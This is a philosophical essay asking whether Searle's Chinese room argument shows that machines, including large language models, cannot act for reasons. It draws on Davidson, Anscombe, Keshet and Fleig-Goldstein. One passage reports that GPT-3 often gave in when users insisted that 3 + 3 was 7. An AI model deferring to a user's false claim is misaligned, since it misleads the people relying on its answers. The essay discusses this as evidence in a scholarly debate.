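# Does the Chinese room argument show that machines cannot act for reasons?

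## The Chinese room argument and what it is to act for a reason

The Chinese room argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind against the idea that a computer could understand language, or have a mind of any kind, just by running the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in 1980, and philosophers have argued about it ever since. It centres on a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces faultless answers in Chinese by following a book of rules.

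Searle's argument is about understanding, but people also explain what machines do by citing reasons. They say that the car braked because it saw a cyclist, or that the chess program gave up its queen in order to force mate. Whether such explanations are ever literally true of a machine is a question about agency, the capacity to act, and a conclusion about understanding Chinese doesn't immediately settle it. To connect the two, we need to be clear about what Searle denies to a program and what acting for a reason requires.

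### The room

Searle was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In a story of this kind, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Any reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could answer too, because the programmers had given it a "script", information about what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle called this view "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind.

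MIT's *Minds, brains, and programs* (2015), an annotated abridgement of the 1980 paper, gives the thought experiment in Searle's own words. Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He cannot read Chinese, and is not confident that he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols of one batch to those of another. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. Searle follows the rules and hands back certain shapes in response to certain others. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the shapes he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.

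After a while Searle gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside the room can tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker. The same people also send in stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in both languages look equally good from outside, but he understands the English stories and is only matching shapes in Chinese. This comparison is important to the argument because it holds the person and the outward performance fixed and varies only the understanding. Searle leaves it out of his short 1999 summary, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in *The Chinese Room Argument*.

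Searle concludes that he understands nothing of the Chinese stories, and that Schank's computer understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks. He expects the objection that understanding comes in degrees, and he agrees that it does. He understands English fully, French less well, German worse still, and Chinese not at all, but his argument depends only on the clear cases of full understanding and none.

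### A narrow argument and a wider one

Philosophers have drawn two arguments from this story, one narrow and one broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the narrow one as a reductio, which refutes a view by deriving something false from it. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that would make any system running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program himself without coming to understand Chinese. So strong AI is false.

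The logic is sound enough, since a claim about every system that runs a program fails if a single system runs it and does not understand. The argument therefore depends on the premise that Searle in the room does not understand Chinese, for which he offers little more than that it seems to him "quite obvious". The conclusion is also more modest than people often suppose. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts the brain as one, but he denies that running a program is enough. On its own, the narrow argument shows little about action, because it concerns understanding a language, which many creatures manage without. Most people would say that a dog, which understands no Chinese, goes to the kitchen because it wants its dinner.

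The wider argument has more. Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, one of his Reith Lectures for BBC radio, began from what a digital computer is. Engineers specify its operations purely formally: when the machine is in such a state and finds such a symbol on its tape, it erases the symbol, say, or prints another, and moves into a new state. Nothing in that specification mentions what the symbol stands for. Searle calls this formal side of things syntax, and contrasts it with semantics, which is what symbols mean. Thoughts have semantics. Someone who is thinking about Kansas City, or wishing for a cold beer, is in a state with a certain content: it is about Kansas City, or about beer. From these materials Searle builds the following argument:

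1. Computer programs consist entirely of syntax.
2. Minds have contents, which is to say semantics.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So no program is sufficient, by itself, to give a system a mind.

Searle regards the claim about programs as true by definition, the claim about minds as an obvious fact, and the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics as a conceptual truth. (He adds a further premise, that brains cause minds, but only to reach other conclusions, about how brains work and what an artificial mind would need.)

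The thought experiment's role in the argument is not quite clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as the support for the claim about syntax and semantics. In the lecture, Searle uses it only to remind his listeners of something they knew all along. If the claim is a conceptual truth, doubts about the thought experiment do not weaken the argument, but if the thought experiment is the evidence for the claim, they do. Anyone who does not find the claim self-evident will have to treat the thought experiment as evidence for it.

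Searle also insists that the result does not depend on the state of technology. A computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would be in the same position as the fastest machine anyone could build, because both run programs and programs are syntax. Better performance only yields better simulation, and a computer simulation of a storm does not make anyone wet. If the argument works, it applies to any computer that is supposed to have a mind because of the program it runs.

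The Chinese room argument could threaten machine agency because its conclusion covers every mental state with content, including beliefs, desires and intentions as well as the understanding of sentences. If acting for a reason involves such states, the argument implies that running a program is not enough to act for a reason. Searle himself denies that computers act for reasons.

### Intrinsic, derived and "as-if" intentionality

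Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality". The term is misleading here because it sounds like "intending" but covers much more. In a note to the 1980 paper, Searle defines it as the feature by which mental states are directed at objects and states of affairs in the world. Beliefs, desires and intentions all have intentionality, but a vague anxiety about nothing in particular does not.

A person's desire for a piece of chocolate is about chocolate even if nobody else ever learns of it or interprets it. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, and others call it original. The printed sentence "There is chocolate in the cupboard" is also about chocolate, but only because English speakers use those marks in that way, so its intentionality is derived. When people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, Searle takes this as a figure of speech. In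 his view, the door has no knowledge, not even derived knowledge, and merely behaves as if it had some. He thinks the metaphor comes naturally because tools are extensions of human purposes, and that it proves nothing. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held that even a thermostat has beliefs. Searle recalls asking him which ones, and McCarthy answering that there were three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that the temperature is fine.

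A related distinction separates features that depend on observers from features that do not. A banknote is money only because people treat it as money, so being money is observer-relative, while the weight of the paper is observer-independent. Searle counts derived intentionality as observer-relative too. *Chinese Room Argument*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports his answer to the point that the symbols passing through the room are meaningful Chinese characters. He holds that any meaning the process borrows from them exists only for the Chinese speakers outside. He denies that a program has intrinsic intentionality.

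Searle holds two other views that make his position more demanding than these definitions suggest. First, he ties intrinsic intentionality to consciousness, at least in the sense that an intrinsically intentional state must be one that could become conscious. The bare idea of aboutness without an interpreter does not require this. Second, in the 1990s he came to hold that computation is itself observer-relative, because someone can assign a computational interpretation to anything. He had already suggested this in the lecture, where he described the pen on his desk as a computer with a very boring program, "Stay there." One can accept the 1984 argument and reject both views.

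### Belief, desire and the question "Why?"

The most influential account of acting for a reason comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). On this account, a reason explains an action by showing what the person saw in doing it. This requires two states of mind, a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, a sailor eases the jib because he wants to stop the mainsail from backing and believes that easing the jib will stop it. Davidson calls such a pair the primary reason for the action.

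The term "pro attitude" is deliberately broad. It covers desires, moral principles, tastes, social conventions and passing whims, and it does not require the agent to think the action a good idea. Davidson gives the example of a man who might want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever believing it would be worth doing.

The belief and the attitude both justify the action and cause it. They justify it in what Davidson admits is a "somewhat anaemic" sense: from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for it. Even the paint-drinker's action is justified in this sense. The causal claim was controversial because many philosophers at the time, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, believed that reasons could not be causes. Davidson replied that justification alone leaves something out, since a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not do it for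 that reason. For example, James might want to please his mother and know that going to church would please her, but go this Sunday only to get out of the rain. His wish to please her would still justify the visit, but it does not explain it, because it did not cause him to go. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, Davidson was mainly responsible for making the causal view dominant again.

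Louis Longin's *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) summarises Davidson's account as requiring that the right mental states cause the action "in the right way", but the right way has proved hard to specify. Davidson concedes in his introduction that his 1963 essay anticipated a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action but did not provide one. He later decided that any analysis of the freedom to act must use the notion of intention itself. So if states resembling beliefs and desires caused a machine's behaviour, the machine would meet Davidson's necessary conditions, but whether it acted for a reason would still be open to argument.

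Davidson was arguing against Elizabeth Anscombe, among others. In *Intention* (1957), she proposes that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. She specifies this sense, in a sentence Lilian O'Brien quotes in *Actions and questions*, as the one in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. Anscombe sees that this risks being circular, because it explains acting for a reason in terms of reasons for acting. To avoid this, she looks at the answers that reject the question.

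Someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question "Why?" The question also does not apply when a person discovers what he is doing only by noticing it, as a man might notice that he is blocking somebody's view. Nor does it apply to a muscular spasm on the edge of sleep, where the sleeper knows of the jerk without having to look but does not know its cause in that way. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" accepts the question but has nothing much to report. Some answers give a cause rather than a reason. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" explains why the cup fell, but the speaker did not see being startled as a reason to knock it off.

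When the question does apply, the answers often form a series. Anscombe imagines a man moving his arm up and down at a pump. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the water supply of a house, and fills the water supply to poison the people who live there, since the water is contaminated. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is already doing, and the order of the answers is the order of his reasons. Anscombe does not suppose that he recites these steps to himself, or that an inner event of intending accompanies the movement of his arm and makes it intentional.

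Anscombe does hold that he knows what he is up to without observing himself. Her example is a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if the detective's list differs from what is in the basket, the mistake is in the detective's record, whereas if the shopper's list differs, the mistake is in what the shopper did. Knowledge of one's own intentional action is like the shopper's list, in that it guides the action rather than reporting on it from outside. Anscombe also calls it practical knowledge, and *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* notes that she takes the term from medieval philosophers, Aquinas in particular.

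On Davidson's account, an investigator would examine the states that caused a machine's behaviour and ask whether they were beliefs and desires. Anscombe denies that motives are causes, and on her account the investigator would examine how the machine relates to what it does. A robot that could report its actions only by reading its own log would be in the detective's position, however rich its inner states. It might come close to acting for a reason by Davidson's standard but fail by Anscombe's.

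### One act, several descriptions

Davidson and Anscombe agree that an act is intentional only under a description. In Davidson's example, a man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one act with four descriptions, and it is intentional under "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the prowler". The man neither wanted to alert anyone nor believed he was doing so. If asked why he had alerted the prowler, he would give the reply Anscombe describes, that he did not know he was doing that. So we can't say whether someone acted for a reason without specifying which description of the act we mean.

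In the Chinese room, too, an act can be intentional under one description but not under another. Suppose Searle copies out characters that tell the people outside, in Chinese, that a man did not eat a hamburger. He intentionally copies the shapes that the rules call for, and he has a good reason to do so. But he does not intentionally tell anyone about the man and the hamburger, because he has no idea that the characters mention them. So Searle acts for a reason, but his reason has nothing to do with the conversation. This leaves open whether anything else in the room is telling people about hamburgers. Nor does the point carry over neatly to a computer, which does not read its program in English and decide to follow it, and so may lack even Searle's reason for copying shapes.

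### Which kind of agency is in question

In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Constantine Sandis (2021) distinguishes the reasons why something behaves as it does from the reasons for which it acts, a distinction that everyday talk about machines blurs. There are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does. Its programming and current surroundings may explain its behaviour completely, but they need not be reasons for which it acts. Sandis illustrates the distinction with his own oversleeping. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, that is a reason why he missed it, but not a consideration he acted on. If he goes to the doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he is acting on that consideration.

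A thermostat switches on the heating because the room is cold, and a woman lights a fire because the room is cold. For the woman, the cold counted in favour of lighting the fire, whereas in the thermostat it closed a circuit, which we can describe completely without supposing that the cold counted for or against anything from the thermostat's point of view. Pointing to the causes of a machine's behaviour, however complicated, is therefore not enough to show that it acts for reasons. Sandis asks whether robots can act in the light of considerations which they take to favour what they do. Taking a consideration to favour an action may require more than Davidson's belief and desire, and philosophers disagree about whether acting for a reason involves it.

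Some theorists use "agent" for much simpler things. Longin adopts a definition of minimal agency from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires a system to mark itself off from its environment, actively regulate its interactions with that environment, and do so according to its own goals or norms. A single living cell qualifies. Longin argues that AI systems do too, though Barandiaran and colleagues were sceptical. Longin says AI systems trivially meet the condition about norms because their makers program them to minimise an error or maximise a reward. This is doubtful, since the definition requires norms that the system itself generates, and a target set by a programmer does not obviously count. Either way, minimal agency does not require a mind, so a machine could have it even if Searle's argument is correct.

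Intentional agency is the capacity to act on beliefs and desires, or on states that play the same roles. Davidson describes this kind of agency, and Searle's argument bears on it directly because beliefs and desires have content. Davidson thought an intentional action could be defined simply as one done for a reason. Someone who thinks the agent must also recognise the reason as a reason will count fewer actions as done for a reason. On both views, whether the Chinese room shows that machines cannot act for reasons is a question about intentional agency. A robot vacuum cleaner's skill at avoiding table legs does not help answer it, and neither does a cell's inability to speak Chinese.

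Moral responsibility requires more than acting for a reason. According to *Anscombe's Intention*, a University of Notre Dame teaching guide to the book, people usually hold one another responsible only for actions that are intentional and under the agent's control. Longin suggests that if an artificial system counted as an agent, it could be a moral agent and bear responsibility for what it did. But being an agent would not be enough to make it responsible. A three-year-old who hides her brother's shoe to stop him going out has acted for a reason, but nobody holds her responsible as they would an adult. Likewise, proof that a machine acts for reasons would not settle whether it is morally responsible.

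## The case that a machine without understanding cannot act for reasons

If acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, we can extend Searle's argument from understanding to action:

1. To act for a reason, a system must have states, such as beliefs and desires, whose content is its own and does not depend on anyone's interpretation.
2. Running a program does not, by itself, give a system states with content of its own.
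3. So running a program does not, by itself, make a system act for reasons.

The second premise restates Searle's 1984 conclusion in terms of intrinsic intentionality. The first premise is an addition to his argument, and it has some intuitive support. A shopping list can include the word "butter" without wanting butter. Suppose a program prints a column of numbers and rings a bell whenever a number passes 100. One office reads the numbers as share prices, and another reads them as river levels. If borrowed content were enough for having a reason, the program would be ringing the bell to announce a boom in one office and to warn of a flood in the other. A person's reason for ringing a bell doesn't depend in this way on how the audience interprets it.

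This premise relies on the distinction between original and derived content, which some philosophers accept even though they disagree with Searle about much else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Jerry Fodor among them, although he was one of the main developers of the computational theory of mind. Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction because he holds that all intentionality is derived, including our own. On his view, having derived content would not set a machine apart from people.

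Content may also be neither wholly intrinsic nor dependent on an observer. In a 2014 exchange of letters with Searle in The New York Review of Books, Luciano Floridi compares information to food. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism, but it isn't a matter of opinion, and sand is never food. Similarly, a state might be about something relative to the system that uses it, without an outside interpreter. Floridi doesn't apply this idea to machines, which he agrees cannot think or know. Searle replies that all information depends on conscious minds, because it is either part of somebody's conscious thought or derived from such thought, as the information in a book is.

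### Searle on robots and motives

Searle applied his argument to action from the beginning. In his 1980 paper he imagines that the room is inside a robot, which critics had proposed as a way of connecting the symbols to the world. Without his knowing it, some of the symbols that reach him come from a television camera, and some of the symbols he hands back drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs. Searle says that such a robot has no intentional states and is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program". The man inside does not see what the camera picks up, and he does not intend to move the robot's arm.

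If Davidson is right that reasons are causes, a physical explanation of a movement need not compete with an explanation by reasons. A neurologist could say that a patient's arm went up because certain cells fired in her motor cortex, and it could still be true that she raised it to attract a nurse. The mention of wiring therefore does not settle whether the robot acts for reasons, and the remark depends on the claim that the robot has no intentional states. Searle accepts that if a robot behaved just like a human being, we would naturally suppose that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we would drop the idea and regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy" if we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did.

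Dyer (1990), in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, finds a related argument in Searle's early writings, which he calls "Doing Versus Knowing". According to this argument, intentionality is whatever makes humans know what they are doing, and computers do what they do without knowing it. Dyer, a computer scientist, summarised the argument to rebut it. His version is closer to Anscombe than to Davidson, because it says that machines lack knowledge of their own actions.

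In "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014), Searle reviewed books by Floridi and Nick Bostrom for The New York Review of Books. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that machines far more intelligent than people might pursue goals that are disastrous for us. Searle answers that they would have no goals to pursue. He says that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, 2014). The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes another passage, in which Searle finds it easy to imagine somebody programming robots to kill every human they recognise. He finds it unrealistic that computers would set out to destroy us because of their own beliefs and desires, since they have none.

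Searle gives two grounds for this. The first is that computation in a machine is observer-relative. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a blog post that quotes the review at length, includes his example of adding 2 and 2. A person who does the sum really is adding, whatever anyone else thinks. A pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes that we interpret as addition, and there is "no psychological reality" to what happens inside it. The second ground is consciousness. Searle agrees that behaviour is all we need from a machine that flies a plane or plays chess, but he argues that a malicious motive must be a real motive, which requires consciousness.

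McGinn (2014), in a letter to the same magazine, supported the point about computation, praising Searle for exposing a confusion between intrinsic and projected information. But the point counts less against machine motives than Searle needs it to. Searle himself says that the electrical changes in a calculator are observer-independent. A robot's circuits likewise change state and turn its wheels whether or not anyone calls this computing. If computation is only an interpretation, then a robot's motives could not consist in its computing, but they might still consist in what its circuits do. New Savanna similarly complains that Searle is quibbling over a word, when the real issue is whether anyone could build intelligence out of such circuits.

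So the argument depends on consciousness, and Searle needs to show both that motives require it and that computers lack it. In Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), an online discussion of the review, one commenter objects that Searle compares human thought with a spell-checking program and then rules out psychological states in every computational system. This objection seems fair, because a spell-checker's apparent lack of desires tells us little about a machine that is organised quite differently. Hibbard objects that the danger of artificial intelligence lies in its behaviour and not in its motives, but Searle could accept this point about risk without granting that machines have reasons.

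### Keshet on language models

The most detailed recent version of the argument concerns large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and use tools. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that these models are not agents in the sense that moral responsibility requires. Keshet calls them transformer-based systems, after the type of network most of them use.

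Keshet's first premise is that moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments. When we hold someone responsible for an action, we treat it as something they can answer for, justify or disown. We can blame a man who deliberately deceives a friend because the deceit expresses a commitment to a course of action. If he injures the friend during an epileptic seizure, we don't blame him, because the movement expresses no commitment.

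The second premise is that commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she is committed to. If she fails, she can later recognise this and admit the failure or repudiate the promise. Keshet contrasts such cases with a thermometer that displays the wrong temperature. The thermometer is malfunctioning, but it isn't mistaken, because the reading means something only to its users and designers.

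The third premise identifies this kind of agency with the free will that matters for responsibility. On Keshet's account, a free agent acts for reasons, controls its actions and regards them as its own, though those actions may have causes. The fourth premise is that transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their outputs as their own actions. It follows that they are not responsible for what they produce.

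The paper's title refers to how these models write. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and a further procedure selects one. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 70 per cent and "no" 30 per cent, a procedure that always takes the most likely token will produce "yes" every time. One that draws at random in these proportions will produce "no" about three times in ten. Developers can adjust the draw by making the probabilities more or less even, or by limiting it to the most probable tokens. Because of the randomness, the same prompt can lead to different answers, which a user might take as a sign that the model is choosing between them. Keshet replies that randomness makes an output unpredictable but does not make anyone its author.

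This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that variation proves choice, but it is not evidence against agency. Always choosing the most likely token would remove the randomness without showing whether the model acts for reasons. That depends on how the model arrives at its probabilities, so Keshet's case must rest on the claim that nothing in this process has meaning for the model.

Keshet supports the claim partly by appealing to Searle and partly by pointing to how developers train these systems. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so Keshet argues that it learns statistical regularities in language and not what the language means. A model trained only on text can learn only how tokens relate to other tokens. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad calls the difficulty of getting from such relations to meaning the symbol grounding problem. Keshet thinks that models which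 also process images or sound still rely mainly on associations from text. So-called reasoning models write out intermediate steps, and some methods have them produce several candidate answers and pick one. In Keshet's view, they are not weighing reasons even then, because the selection is based on likelihood, consistency or an external score.

There are two problems with the argument from training. First, what a process selects for need not limit what it produces. Natural selection favours animals for leaving descendants, not for grasping truth or meaning, yet it produced animals with beliefs. Second, next-token prediction is usually only the first stage of training. Keshet says that sampling plays no part in training, but developers commonly follow prediction with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs and the developers adjust it according to how well those outputs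 score. So we can't infer what a model lacks from the fact that its training began with predicting text, though neither point shows that the model's states mean anything to it.

Keshet also considers functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of the part it plays in a system, not the material it consists of. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey made this complaint about Searle, accusing him of treating functionalism as if it were behaviourism.

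Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, a language model might still act for reasons, just as a three-year-old does long before anyone holds her fully responsible. The paper's second premise and its claim that language models lack intrinsic intentionality are more relevant here. If commitment requires content of one's own, and acting for a reason requires at least a minimal commitment to an end, Keshet's argument also implies that language models cannot act for reasons.

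### Can we test for commitment?

One of Keshet's examples is a model that says in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another defends breaking them. Keshet holds that the model cannot reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding. It seems possible to test this by confronting the model with the contradiction and seeing what it does. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) proposes a general way to run such tests without first having to find beliefs or desires inside the machine.

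The proposal starts from the fact that a commitment is not the same as a habit of compliance. A committed vegan may slip, and someone who dislikes the taste of meat may never eat it without being committed to anything. What distinguishes the committed person, according to Fleig-Goldstein, is how she responds when circumstances make the goal harder or easier to achieve. The test has three steps:

1. The investigator specifies a goal and an environment, and looks for the limits on the system's performance, such as its memory, its time or misleading information.
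2. The investigator changes one of those limits.
3. The investigator checks whether the system still does as well as anything with its new limits could do, changing its strategy if necessary.

Fleig-Goldstein calls the ability to pass such tests a meta-reflective capacity, and argues that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity towards that goal. The capacity comes in degrees. One vegan gives in when a restaurant has no vegan food, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third not even then. One system is more committed than another if the conditions under which it fails are only some of those under which the other fails. This ordering is partial, so it does not rank someone who eats meat only out of politeness against someone who eats it only out of hunger.

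The test can also distinguish between people who behave the same way. Suppose two castaways both eat meat to stay alive. One thinks it is wrong but is too weak to resist, while the other thinks veganism does not apply in emergencies. Fleig-Goldstein predicts that a drug that increased willpower might lead the first castaway to refuse the meat, but would make no difference to the second, who was not acting against their own judgment.

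By this standard, some language models already have limited commitments. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would often give in when a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7. Its 2023 successor, GPT-4, held to 6. Fleig-Goldstein takes the change as evidence of a limited commitment to norms of rationality, because GPT-4 usually deferred to users but stopped when deferring led to a false answer. By contrast, some image generators drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised when the user pointed it out, and drew another. Fleig-Goldstein thinks dogs have weak commitments too. A dog that leaves the food on the table alone even when the temptation grows is more committed than one that gives in at once.

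If this account is right, Keshet's second premise faces a dilemma. Either commitment does not require intrinsic intentionality, or passing the tests shows that a system has whatever inner states commitment requires. Fleig-Goldstein does not choose between these possibilities. If inner states are necessary, behaviour can reveal them, just as a recall test can reveal how much someone remembers without showing where the brain stores those memories.

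Keshet could reply that the tests detect only behaviour that we can interpret as commitment. Fleig-Goldstein's own examples give this reply some support. A smart toaster that went on toasting when unplugged, fetched bread when it had none and ordered more online when the bread box was empty would count as committed to making toast. Even a stream that finds its way round obstacles might count as having a very weak commitment to reaching low ground. Fleig-Goldstein accepts these results, adding only that such commitments are too weak to make anything responsible. But the stream doesn't care where it ends up, and the investigator chose the goal. Passing the test shows that a system pursues an end flexibly and persistently. We would need a further argument to show that the end is the system's own, as the first premise of the extended argument requires.

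The account still weakens Keshet's argument, because it turns the claim that language models cannot correct or stand by what they say into a prediction about particular models, which could be true of some and false of others. Only the claim about intrinsic intentionality cannot be tested this way.

### From "not enough" to "absent"

The extended argument concludes that a program is not enough, by itself, to make a machine act for reasons. It doesn't follow that a machine running a program does not act for reasons. For example, being a mammal is not enough to make an animal a dog, but many mammals are dogs.

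Searle counts the brain as a thinking machine. Towards the end of his 1980 paper he allows that a digital computer could think, if "digital computer" means anything we can correctly describe as running a program, because that description fits us too. He denies only that something could think *solely* because it ran the right program. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he corrected the biologist John Maynard Smith, who had attributed to him the view that a computer could not be conscious because it contained transistors instead of neurons. Some quite different material might do, Searle wrote, provided it had the relevant causal powers of the brain, just as an aeroplane needs no feathers but must be able to overcome gravity as birds do.

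So one can accept the extended argument and still think that some robot acts for reasons because of something other than its program. Fodor took a similar view of belief in 1980. He agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain does not guarantee having beliefs, but thought that the right causal connections with the world might supply them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers makes a related point with a parody. A recipe consists of symbols, and symbols are not sufficient for crumbliness, but it would be silly to infer that nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Unlike a program on paper, a computer running a program is a physical object with physical effects.

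To show that a particular machine does not act for reasons, one must add the premise that nothing about the machine other than its program gives its states content of their own. Searle often writes as if this were true of computers. He says that only something with the causal powers of a brain can have intentionality, and that water pipes, stones and toilet paper, all of which could run a program, are the wrong kind of stuff. But if the same program can run on toilet paper, that shows at most that the program is not the source of content. It does not establish what a silicon chip can or can't do. In the 2014 review, Searle admits that we don't yet know how much of the brain's biochemistry is essential, and suggests that an artificial brain might use entirely different substances, as an artificial heart does. Maynard Smith, replying to Searle's 1990 letter, asked what consciousness depends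 on if it depends neither on what the parts are nor on how they are arranged. Searle had said in the letter that an understanding of consciousness would most likely come from biological research, but that leaves open which other materials would work.

Searle's remarks about the mechanical dummy suggest a more cautious premise, that once a program explains a robot's behaviour, we have no reason left to credit it with a mind. But a complete account of a dog's nervous system might explain all its movements without mentioning that it wanted its dinner, and nobody would conclude that the dog wanted nothing. Searle can answer that dogs are made of much the same stuff as we are, with similar eyes, noses and skin. This is one of his two grounds for ascribing minds to them, the other being that we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour. The physical similarity is a reason to be more confident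 about dogs than about robots. It justifies suspending judgement about whether the robot has reasons, but not denying that it does.

Keshet supplies the missing step for language models by holding that input-output mappings fully characterise how they operate. This may be true in one sense, but a list of everything a person would do in every possible situation would be complete in the same sense, and it would not tell us whether she did any of it for a reason. To reach the conclusion, Keshet needs the stronger claim that no further fact about the model's internal organisation, history, connections with the world or anything else could give its states meaning.

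The philosopher Fred Dretske agrees with Searle that adding machines do not add and that we do the adding with their help. He holds that states have genuine content only if they have the right history, through natural selection or learning, and a calculator has no such history. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his account seems to allow genuine content in an artificial system that acquired its states by learning. Whether a given machine has genuine content would then depend on its history, which the Chinese room argument does not address.

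### From language to everything else

The argument also leaves a gap between failing to understand a language and having no states with content. Dogs do not understand a language, but they act on what they see and want.

Searle cannot object to the example, because his 1980 paper says that we find it natural to ascribe intentionality to dogs, apes and monkeys, and he thinks we are right to do so. *Animal Minds* (Searle 2010) states that many species have consciousness, intentionality and thought processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the point to machines, saying that a sophisticated robot might have the beliefs and desires of a dog without understanding any human language.

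One premise that would close this gap is that only creatures with language have beliefs, desires and intentions. Glock, in *Animal Minds: A Non-Representationalist Approach*, calls this view "lingualism" and argues against it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains, one of René Descartes's two arguments that animals do not think was that they do not speak. Davidson, too, came to hold that a creature has thoughts only if it can interpret the speech of others. A lingualist can argue that if a machine doesn't understand language, it has no beliefs or desires, and so does not act for reasons. But the same argument implies that the dog does not act for reasons, and nor does a baby who reaches for a toy. Searle will need a different premise, as will anyone who finds that result harder to believe than lingualism.

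Searle himself extends the argument from language to desires with the general claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. If that claim is true, no program could be enough to produce a dog's desire for a walk or a speaker's grasp of a sentence. This works for those who find the claim self-evident, but anyone who accepted it because of the thought experiment still lacks grounds for applying it to desires, since the experiment gave them evidence only about language.

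The robot version of the room supplies some of the missing evidence. In it, the man handles camera signals and motor commands as well as questions about hamburgers, but he neither sees what is in front of the robot nor intends to move its arm. Dogs can see and intend things, so Searle can say that following a program gives the man neither a dog's mind nor a Chinese speaker's. But the man's lack of these states counts against the robot only if the robot could not have them unless he did, and many of Searle's critics think it could.

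The 2014 review points to a third premise, that real motivation requires consciousness. This would explain why the dog has reasons and the robot does not, provided that dogs are conscious and robots are not. The philosopher Terry Horgan agrees that genuine intentionality depends on conscious experience, and he takes this to be the real moral of the Chinese room. If the premise is true and a given machine is not conscious, both gaps in the argument close, because it no longer matters what else the machine has besides its program or whether it understands a language. But the thought experiment cannot show that the machine is not conscious. The man in the room is conscious both when he answers in English and when he copies out Chinese, so we cannot learn anything about what a system without consciousness could do by comparing the two.

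## The view that machines can act without understanding

The extended argument assumes that acting for a reason requires states whose content belongs to the system itself. Some philosophers accept what Searle says about understanding but still hold that machines act. They think a machine can get things done, and get better at doing them, even though what it handles means nothing to it. The best-known defender of this position is Luciano Floridi, who argued with Searle about information in 2014. In a 2025 interview with Public Seminar, Floridi said that Searle is right to call computers syntactic engines, and that this applies to every form of AI, including neural networks.

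This position is compatible with Searle's if its defenders take acting to be something like minimal agency. If they mean acting for reasons, they need to explain how a consideration can count in favour of anything for a system that understands nothing.

### Three criteria and a level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted to be able to say that a piece of software had done good or evil without first settling whether it had a mind. They called their subject "mind-less morality", and proposed three criteria for being an agent:

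- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: the system can change the rules by which its state changes.

None of the criteria mentions meaning, so a system that handles symbols purely by their shapes could meet them all. Searle's original room does not meet them all, because it only answers questions and the programmers outside improve the rules. But if the rule book also told Searle to send out a note every morning and to rewrite certain rules depending on the replies, the room would meet all three criteria, and Searle would still understand no Chinese.

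An ordinary thermostat responds to its surroundings by closing a circuit when the room gets cold. It is not autonomous, because it does nothing until the temperature changes, and it is not adaptable, because its rule stays the same. A thermostat with a clock that turns the heating down at eleven every night is arguably autonomous. If it also learns that the house warms up slowly and starts switching the heating on earlier, it is adaptable too, and so it counts as an agent.

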